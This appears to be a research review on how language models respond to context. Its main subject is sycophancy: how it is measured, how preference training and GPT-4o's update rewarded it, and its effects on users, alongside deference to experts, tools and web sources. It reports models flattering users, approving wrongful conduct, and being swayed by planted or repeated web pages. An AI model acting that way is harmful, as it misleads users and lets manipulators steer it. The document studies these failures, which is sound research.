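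The two largest models weighed relevance and probability differently. With a plain prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B rated supporting conditionals 30 points higher out of 100 than irrelevant ones, after allowing for conditional probability. Llama 3.1 70B rated them only 1 point higher and relied mainly on probability. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's difference to 19 points, so the prompt's format affected how much relevance counted. People also consider relevance when they judge whether a conditional is acceptable, and doing so isn't an error. But the models combined relevance and probability less consistently than people did, and the larger models were not always closer to human judgments.

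### Long documents and conversations

Accuracy often falls as the context grows, but a longer context usually contains more distracting material. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the two effects by keeping the length fixed and changing the filler. Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to find a stored value among either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. With neutral text, four of the five stayed between 97% and 100% correct up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them stayed in that range up to 32,000. The share of attention on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' prediction error, while length accounted for 2% to 8%.

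By contrast, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B even when the filler was only blank space, though commercial models were generally more robust. The findings may be compatible, because the first study tested only whether models could find a fact, while the second also required them to use it to solve a problem.

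Reading long texts can also change a model's opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 political survey questions before and after they read texts of up to 80,000 words. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.0%, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4% and Grok 4 27.2%. When the models searched for material themselves, the changes were smaller, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Shifts generally grew with the amount read when the texts were conservative, but tended to appear early when the texts were progressive.

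Not all of these shifts show undue influence. The politically leaning texts may have contained good arguments, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models drifted from the intended behaviour over many turns, but that the drift then levelled off and reminders of the goal reduced it.

### Which effects written reasoning reduces

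Written reasoning helped most with rewritten and shuffled premises. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 original and rewritten versions of the same puzzles at four levels of reasoning effort and counted how often its answers to the two versions agreed. Agreement rose from 79.2% without reasoning to 96.0% at low effort and 99.4% at high effort. But with 2,048 people in the line, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original version and only 65.0% on the rewritten one. The researchers also presented these longer puzzles differently, so length alone may not explain the failure. Order still matters on some harder problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that order significantly affected reasoning models on every type of problem tested, and that shuffling helped on one type.

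Reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to typos, missing words and extra spaces. In Romanou and colleagues' test, these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

The evidence is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning protects models from irrelevant text. It largely reversed the harm in the collider tasks, but the models in Lee and colleagues' study lost accuracy despite reasoning at length. Their longer answers were also less accurate when distractors were present, although harder questions may have caused both the length and the errors. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant text made models reason more briefly about the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning mentioned the extra text only to dismiss it, so a reader would not have noticed that the text had shortened the reasoning.

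Anchoring and framing effects did not shrink with longer reasoning in Kraishan's experiment, though the range of reasoning lengths was limited. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek R1 used about 1,600. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and was not statistically significant.

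## Agreement with the user: measurement and causes

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user or excessive flattery. Unlike a typo or a stray number, a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model should often give it some weight. To measure sycophancy, researchers therefore have to decide how much agreement would have been reasonable.

### Facts, praise and conduct

Factual sycophancy, a shift towards a user's unsupported false belief, is the easiest kind to recognise. If a model normally answers that Paris is the capital of France but agrees with a user who believes it is Nice, anyone can check that the new answer is wrong.

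Inflated praise overstates the quality of a user's work or ideas. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who proposed a paper on sycophantic AI and belief formation, a topic Gemini 3 Pro called "strong, timely, and high-impact". The praise may have been deserved, but one reply is not enough to tell. A researcher would have to test whether the model also praises weak ideas, or praises the same idea less when someone else proposes it.

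Social sycophancy is excessive approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you". A test of factual agreement would count this reply as independent because it contradicts the user, even though many users would hope to hear it.

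### Three standard tests

The simplest test adds a user's belief to the question, for example "I believe the answer is Nice", and compares the model's answer with its answer to the question alone. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which such statements led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to late layers, where the user's opinion overrode facts the model had learned.

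Another test measures how often a model changes a correct answer when challenged, often with just "Are you sure?" People question wrong answers more often than right ones, so a challenge is weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users challenge 30% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. After a challenge, the odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the model should be about 82% sure. It has reason to check its answer, but not to change it unless it finds an error.

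Counting every change of answer as sycophancy can therefore mislead. Fanous and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on mathematical and medical questions, but models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same study found more agreement when users gave their view in the original question than when they objected afterwards.

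A question can also presuppose the user's belief. For example, "Why did France move its capital to Nice?" assumes that the move happened. A model passes if it corrects the premise and fails if it invents a reason. This test needs a control, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will also fail. If the model correctly answers "Did France move its capital to Nice?" but explains the move when asked why it happened, missing knowledge did not cause the failure.

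### Separating the user from the opinion

None of these tests shows whether a model responds to an opinion as evidence or to the fact that the opinion is the user's. BASIL, the framework that Atwell and colleagues developed, separates the two by asking for the same probability under three conditions. In one task, the model reads part of a negotiation and estimates the chance of a deal, given that both sides are willing to compromise:

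- **Unattributed:** the prompt gives the willingness to compromise as a known fact and mentions nobody's opinion.
- **Third party:** a person with a common first name believes there will be a deal because both sides are willing to compromise.
- **User:** the sentence is the same, but begins with "I believe".

The other tasks ask whether an action is moral and whether it is socially acceptable. The measure is the change in log odds from one condition to the next:

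user shift = log odds with the user's belief − log odds with the third party's belief

Suppose a model gives a deal a probability of 60% when the prompt contains no opinion, 65% when it contains a third party's opinion, and 75% when it attributes the same opinion to the user. The log odds (using natural logarithms) are 0.41, 0.62 and 1.10. The third party's opinion adds 0.21, and attributing it to the user adds another 0.48. A researcher who compared only the first and last conditions would find a shift of 0.69 and attribute all of it to sycophancy.

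These are the average shifts when the models stated a percentage once:

| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's | From no opinion to the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
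| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |

Every model moved further towards the user's opinion than towards a third party's, and all six differences were statistically significant. The differences varied greatly in size. A shift of 0.624 would move an estimate from 50% to 65%, while a shift of 0.069 would move it to about 52%. Controlling for the response to a third party also changes the models' ranking. GPT-4o mini moved further overall than Phi-4, but most of its movement was a response to any opinion, whoever held it, and its extra response to the user was less than half of Phi-4's.

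The size of the shift also depends on how the researchers obtained the probabilities and on the prompt's wording. When they sampled five answers to each question, the extra shift for the user stayed positive in every model, but for Llama 3.2 1B it fell from 1.163 to 0.350. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing "believe" to "am pretty sure" raised the user shift from 0.62 to 0.86.

The comparison between the user and the third party is cleaner than the comparison with no opinion, because the unattributed condition presents the evidence as a known fact, while the other two present it as somebody's reason for a belief. A model might reasonably give such a reason less weight, which could explain the slightly negative figures for the Llama models. Comparing the user with the third party still assumes that both are equally reliable. Nothing in these prompts suggests otherwise, but in a real conversation a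 user may know much more about the matter than a stranger would.

Atwell and colleagues separately test whether the shift makes a model less rational. They collect the model's initial probability for an outcome and its estimates of how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should have given. The error is the distance between that probability and the one the model gave.

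For example, a model might give a deal a 50% chance and rate willingness to compromise as twice as likely if a deal follows than if none does. Once it learns that the parties are willing to compromise, it should raise the chance to 67%. If the user's opinion then pushes the model's estimate up by 10 points, the error grows if the model had already gone to 75% but shrinks, though for no good reason, if it had stopped at 55%. The results followed this pattern. The user's opinion increased the models' average error by 0.03 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had already moved too far, and reduced it by 0.09 to 0.36 when they had not moved far enough.

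Much of that pattern is arithmetic, since pushing up an estimate that is already too high increases its error. Over all cases, the change in error ranged from −0.032 for Mistral 7B to +0.059 for Llama 3.2 1B, which is small compared with the errors of 0.20 to 0.45 that the models made when the user gave no opinion. The standard also leaves out the user's opinion, so if that opinion deserves some weight, part of the movement counted as error is a reasonable update.

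### How training rewards agreement

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by rewarding responses people like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). One common signal comes from a preference model, a network trained on people's choices between responses to predict which one they would prefer.

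If people prefer agreement, the preference model will learn to reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that human raters and preference models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct one. Users with a false belief are especially likely to prefer the agreeable response, because it looks accurate to them.

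Other reward signals can reduce a model's tendency to agree with the user, depending on how the signals are weighted. In a simplified case, the user is wrong, one signal gives 1 point to a correct answer, and another gives 1 point to an answer the user likes. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and user approval 0.3, the correct answer scores 0.7 and the agreeable one 0.3. If the weights change to 0.45 and 0.55, the agreeable answer scores higher, although neither signal has changed.

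OpenAI believes that something similar happened to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update fully released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined changes to memory and newer data with an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

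OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same preferences and included no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

This is OpenAI's early explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no test of the model retrained without the new signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Sycophancy may also have causes other than preference training. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may take a request for help as a request to confirm the user's idea, or may favour examples that fit the user's text because it learned to write plausible continuations.

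### Approval of what users did

Questions about personal conduct rarely have a correct answer to check against, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. They tested 11 models and used GPT-4o to label each response. Their measure is the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving + disapproving responses)

| Material | Average rate for models | Rate for people |
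|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions | 47% | Not measured |

The harmful actions included pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document and lying about having sent some papers.

According to the paper's abstract, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figures for advice show that this must mean percentage points, though many readers will take it as a relative increase. Humans affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, and these differences average 48 points. The counts for each model in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial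 Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), give an average of 87%, more than twice the human rate.

That comparison leaves out most of the responses. Depending on the model, 57% to 86% of replies to the advice requests were neutral or only implicitly approving, as were 69% of the human replies. Cheng and colleagues excluded both categories because human annotators could not reliably distinguish them. When all responses are counted, the preprint's figures show explicit approval in about 25% of model replies and 12% of human ones. Models still approved about twice as often as people, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13. Two of the 11 models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did not exceed the human rate.

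For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong. The models' average approval was 51% when they had to choose between two verdicts and 56% when they could answer freely. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives rates from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. Some of this approval may be general leniency, and a control like BASIL's would help test for that by asking the model to judge the same conduct when somebody else was responsible. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

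### Long conversations and stored profiles

An assistant that remembers its user can draw on more than the current question. Jain and colleagues recruited 38 US students to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation with it, sending an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

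The models answered with no earlier context, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short profile that a model had extracted from it. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with the conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
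| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Context made four of the five models more agreeable, and the stored profile had the largest effect in three of them. The share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose from about 30% to about 75%. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect from GPT-4o's memory in some cases, but had no evidence that it was general.

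A profile of someone's studies and hobbies is hardly evidence about who was right in a quarrel, so these shifts seem unwarranted. Their cause is less certain. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. The conversations also contained replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, the most agreeable model tested, and the other models may have imitated those replies.

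Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT News article about the study, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. The figures for Llama are the least reliable, because long contexts often made it produce nonsense and the researchers excluded 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones.

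The students also rated how well short explanations of policies on topics such as immigration and taxes matched their own politics. Including the conversation in the model's context made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model could correctly infer the student's views, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred these views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A model can mirror someone's politics in this way without saying anything false, just by choosing which policy to describe.

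### Effects on users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference between people who received approval and people who received disapproval:

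| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and training on user feedback would pick up this preference.

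The experiments had no neutral condition, so they do not show how much approval alone changes people's views. Some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some participants may have been in the right, so a greater willingness to apologise was not necessarily an improvement for them. The experiments also measured what people intended just after reading, not whether they later apologised.

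A person can become overconfident even if the model never states anything false. Batista and Griffiths show this for a user who is perfectly rational except for assuming that the model chooses its examples without regard to the user's beliefs.

Suppose Ben is trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. He gives equal odds to "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The second rule is the true one, and under it, he thinks, a fifth of examples would happen to go up by two. Ben proposes the narrow rule, and an agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits. By Bayes' rule, his probability for the narrow rule rises:

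0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83

After two more such examples, Ben's confidence exceeds 99%. But the chatbot would have offered examples like these whichever rule was true, so their real likelihood ratio is 1, and his confidence should still be 50%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a whole population of such users makes no progress on average. If half of the people in Ben's position propose the narrow rule, they end the first round at 83%. The other half propose the broad rule and receive random even numbers. A fifth of them happen to see a sequence that goes up by two and also move to 83%, while the rest rule the narrow rule out. The average is

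0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.50

which is where everyone started. With examples drawn from the true rule regardless of what people proposed, the average belief in the narrow rule would have fallen to 17%. The proof assumes that people propose each hypothesis as often as they believe it. The chatbot then supplies just the mix of examples that they expected, and a rational agent's beliefs do not drift on average when its expectations are met.

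To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1 for three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Instructions to the model determined how it chose its examples:

| How the model chose examples | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
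| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instruction, GPT-5.1 affected people much as it did when instructed to choose examples that confirmed their guesses. They became slightly more confident, and only about one in 17 found the rule. With random examples, five times as many found it, and confidence fell sharply, as it should when new examples refute a guess.

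The contrast with random examples is the strongest result. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant, and 16% of the people who saw random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. It is also unclear whether the uninstructed model was deferring to users. A sequence like 8-10-12 is an obvious next example after 2-4-6, and a model that offered it to everyone would mislead people whose guess was too narrow as much as a model that was trying to agree with them.

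## Deference to other sources, and the cost of reducing it

A model that agrees with a mistaken user may be seeking the user's approval, which preference training rewards, or it may give too much weight to any claim in its context, whoever makes it. If it seeks approval, it should follow users more than anyone else, and should have less reason to agree when the user will never see the answer. If it overweights claims, it should also follow experts, textbooks and search results, and should follow them more than users if they seem more reliable.

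Developers may be able to reduce sycophancy without side effects if agreement with users is a separate tendency. But if it is part of in-context updating, a model that resists mistaken users better may also resist corrections.

### The same false claim from six kinds of source

In October 2026 Shapira and colleagues tested both explanations on two OpenAI models, the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, which another model had picked as the most plausible of the wrong options. The endorsed answer stayed the same, but its source changed:

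| Source | How the claim reached the model |
|---|---|
| User | The user believes this is the answer |
| Third party | A friend of the user, or some other person, picked it |
| Expert | A professor who teaches the subject gives it |
| Reference work | A standard textbook gives it |
| Several sources | Two independent experts agree on it |
| Tool | A lookup tool that the model called returned it |

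Every kind of source led models to adopt wrong answers. Experts, reference works and the lookup tool, which seemed to know the subject, did so far more often than the user. As in the BASIL experiments, the user had more influence than a neutral third party.

The lookup tool was especially influential, but most models followed its answer nearly as often when a user reported it as when the tool returned it directly. The apparent strength of the evidence therefore mattered more than whether it came from the user or the tool. This also means a user can gain much of a tool's influence just by claiming to have used one.

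Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as a Bayesian would.

A model that adopts a wrong answer from an accurate source has not necessarily been unduly influenced, because following such a source can be warranted even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model on its own gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 5%, so the odds are 18 to 1 for A. A source then endorses B. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, it names B 90% of the time when B is correct and 1.1% of the time when A is correct. That is a likelihood ratio of 81 for B, which makes B the better answer by 4.5 to 1. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.25, and A stays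 ahead by 8 to 1. In practice, mistakes tend to fall on plausible options, so the evidence for B would be somewhat weaker in both cases.

In another test, the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers swapped which answer each one endorsed, so that neither always had the more tempting one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a wide margin. This would be surprising if sycophancy toward the user were the main cause of the changes.

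Models can give evidence less weight when it comes from the user. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a note containing the correct information after the models had answered a question wrongly. When the prompt called it a reference note, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its errors and Qwen3 8B corrected 53.7%. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the rates fell to 53.9% and 40.0%.

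### Whether the user will see the answer

A model might follow experts because it treats them as reliable and follow users to get their approval. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see their answer and could respond to it. In the other, they told the models that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

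The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This null result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and whether that person could reply. They also had the models choose between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that always earned a fixed number, so the best choice depended on the audience. These checks indicated that the models could use the information about the audience when it was relevant.

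This is good evidence that the models' agreement with users does not depend on expecting a particular person to read the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the tendency arose, because preference training could have taught a model to agree with users in general, and the model might then agree whether or not anyone will read the answer.

### A trade-off between resisting and updating

If deference to users is part of a wider tendency to defer, models that defer less to users should also learn less from other sources. Shapira and colleagues compared how often each model adopted a user's answer with how often it adopted one from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy. In half the questions, the model's first answer was right and the suggested answer was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

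| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 kept its own answer in 73% of cases when a credible source disagreed, although half of the claims would have corrected an error. A test that covered only user pressure would miss this, and Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5. Attributing the claim to a credible source instead of the user raised adoption by only 6 percentage points in Opus 5, compared with 20 in Sonnet 5. Neither pattern is ideal, since Sonnet 5 follows nearly every claim and Opus 5 rejects most of them.

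A simpler explanation for the difference may be that Opus 5 was more confident in its first answers, and so changed them less often whoever disagreed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it another model's answer and that model's stated accuracy. Gemma's confidence in its first choice predicted whether it changed that choice.

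Whether Gemma could see its first choice also affected how often it changed its answer. It did so in 13.1% of cases when the prompt displayed that choice and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it, although the questions were the same. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure and receives advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Agreement should raise its confidence to 90% and disagreement should lower it to 63%. Both are shifts of 0.85 in log odds, so the model should give agreement and disagreement equal weight.

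To address the confidence explanation, Shapira and colleagues looked at changes within individual models. They added instructions that warned against agreeing too readily with the user but did not mention other sources. For two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they also altered the hidden states to reduce sycophancy. When these measures lowered adoption of the user's answers, adoption of the credible source's answers fell too. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

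Differences in confidence between models cannot explain this result, because each comparison involves only one model. An instruction could still work by making a model more likely to keep its first answer, which would lower both rates even if the model handled users and other sources differently. Comparing Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on questions where they were equally confident would test more directly why they differ, but the study does not include this comparison.

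### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether the two kinds of deference use the same machinery, Shapira and colleagues disabled part of it in the two open models. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user, who had either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For every weight w, they then estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of these responses:

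predicted change in loss = −w × (rate of change of the loss with respect to w)

The loss is high when the model gives a response a low probability, so weights with a large positive score supported the sycophantic responses. The researchers made similar estimates for ordinary questions and instructions and protected the weights that mattered most for those. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

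This pruning lowered the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. It worked on questions not used to choose the weights and on new forms of pressure. Pruning 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Most general abilities survived, though Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

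None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned an expert, a textbook or a tool. Pruning nevertheless made both models less responsive to such sources. The table shows the average shift in log odds towards the answer that a claim endorsed:

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
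| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same amount however confident the model was before, so these results are harder to attribute to a change in confidence than a count of changed answers would be. The pruned models could also still learn from context, working out the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before.

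The original figures also show how heavily the models weighted claims. In natural logarithms, a shift of 5.59 means Llama treated "I believe the answer is B" as evidence of about 270 to 1. It treated a reliable source as evidence of about 660 to 1. On a question with five options, a source that is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, warrants only 36 to 1, or 3.6 in log odds. Some sources in the test, such as several experts who agree, would warrant more. Still, Llama seems to have overweighted nearly every source, and it barely distinguished a reliable source from a user. Some of the updating it lost through pruning may therefore have been excessive.

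The researchers also selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. This set shared 38.8% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a set chosen for recalling facts shared no more than 1%. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore share some weights, but many differ, so a remedy might be able to reduce the first while preserving the second.

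Ma and colleagues found an even larger overlap by a different method. Of the 50 neurons most involved in giving in to pressure on one set of questions, 32 to 45 were also among the 50 most involved in updating on evidence, depending on the model. But they measured both behaviours against a conversation with no second message from the user, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that respond to any follow-up message. The pruning experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the models' behaviour towards sources not used in the selection.

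### What remains of the approval explanation

Some of the results are hard to explain by the weighing of evidence alone. In one pruning test, users said they wanted a certain answer, for example because it would help their argument. A wish is not evidence about a fact, but it changed 57.7% of Llama's answers and 73.6% of Qwen's, compared with 57.4% and 51.3% for statements of belief. The models may have chosen answers that would please the user, or treated "Please let it be B" as an instruction. They may also favour any option that the prompt singles out. Pruning also reduced this effect, so the effect seems to depend on some of the same weights as deference to stated beliefs.

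A user also still has more influence on the model than a neutral third party does. This could reflect a tendency to seek approval, or an assumption that someone asking about a subject knows more about it than an unnamed friend does.

The approval explanation is more plausible for praise and social sycophancy, where there is often no factual claim to weigh. Pruning did not consistently reduce either. Positive feedback on mathematical work, for example, rose from 47.3% to 56.8% in Llama and from 33.8% to 43.2% in Qwen. The study therefore suggests that much of factual sycophancy is in-context updating, while other kinds of sycophancy may have different causes.

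### Documents that contradict what a model knows

Models can also fail to update on documents. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model follows a short passage or note that contradicts an answer it normally gives. Some passages came from an existing dataset whose makers had replaced the correct answer with another. Qwen3.5-9B followed the contradicting text 57.1% of the time. When a user also asserted a third answer, this fell to 44.0%, and the model followed the user instead in 22.5% of cases.

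This test counts keeping the original answer as an error, which He and colleagues call "contextual stubbornness", but whether it is an error depends on the question. If a passage says that Nice is the capital of France and the user asks what the passage says, the model should answer Nice. If the user asks what the capital is, the model should answer Paris, because a mistake in the passage is far more likely than a new capital. The test always treats the passage as right, so a model can score highly by always answering from the passage.

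This deference is a weakness when the documents come from the web. Many assistants add search results to their context, so anyone who can get a page into those results can add a claim to what the model reads. To influence the model, the page only has to look credible or appear in enough copies to look like a consensus, and its author doesn't have to persuade the user or alter the model's weights.

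*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied how models choose between conflicting sources. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organisation, for example about someone's nationality. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources. The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

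This ranking is a reasonable rough guide, but the models could judge the sources only by their labels, because all the sources were fictional, with names built from common patterns such as "The [place] Herald". A fake news site could gain some of the same trust by choosing a similar name and claiming a large readership. When Schuster and colleagues let the models reply that the question had no answer, most models still chose one of the two tables in the majority of cases, although they had too little information to settle the conflict.

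Repeating a less credible source's claim could make the models prefer it to a more credible source's claim, even though copies add no evidence. If a newspaper is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a social media post 60%, four independent posts would narrowly outweigh the newspaper, but four copies of one post should not. A model that counts copies as separate evidence can therefore be swayed by whoever publishes the most copies. Schuster and colleagues connect this weakness with disinformation that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2024. Their fine-tuning method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

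### Instructions

The cheapest remedy for sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues tried two such instructions. A gentle one asked the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing, and a firmer one told it to put truth above the user's approval and not to change its answer just because the user objected. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

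| Test | No instruction | Gentle | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed when the user states a belief or doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| Answers changed when the user wants a certain answer | 57.7% | 4.3% | 19.0% |
| Answers changed when the user claims to have a reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |

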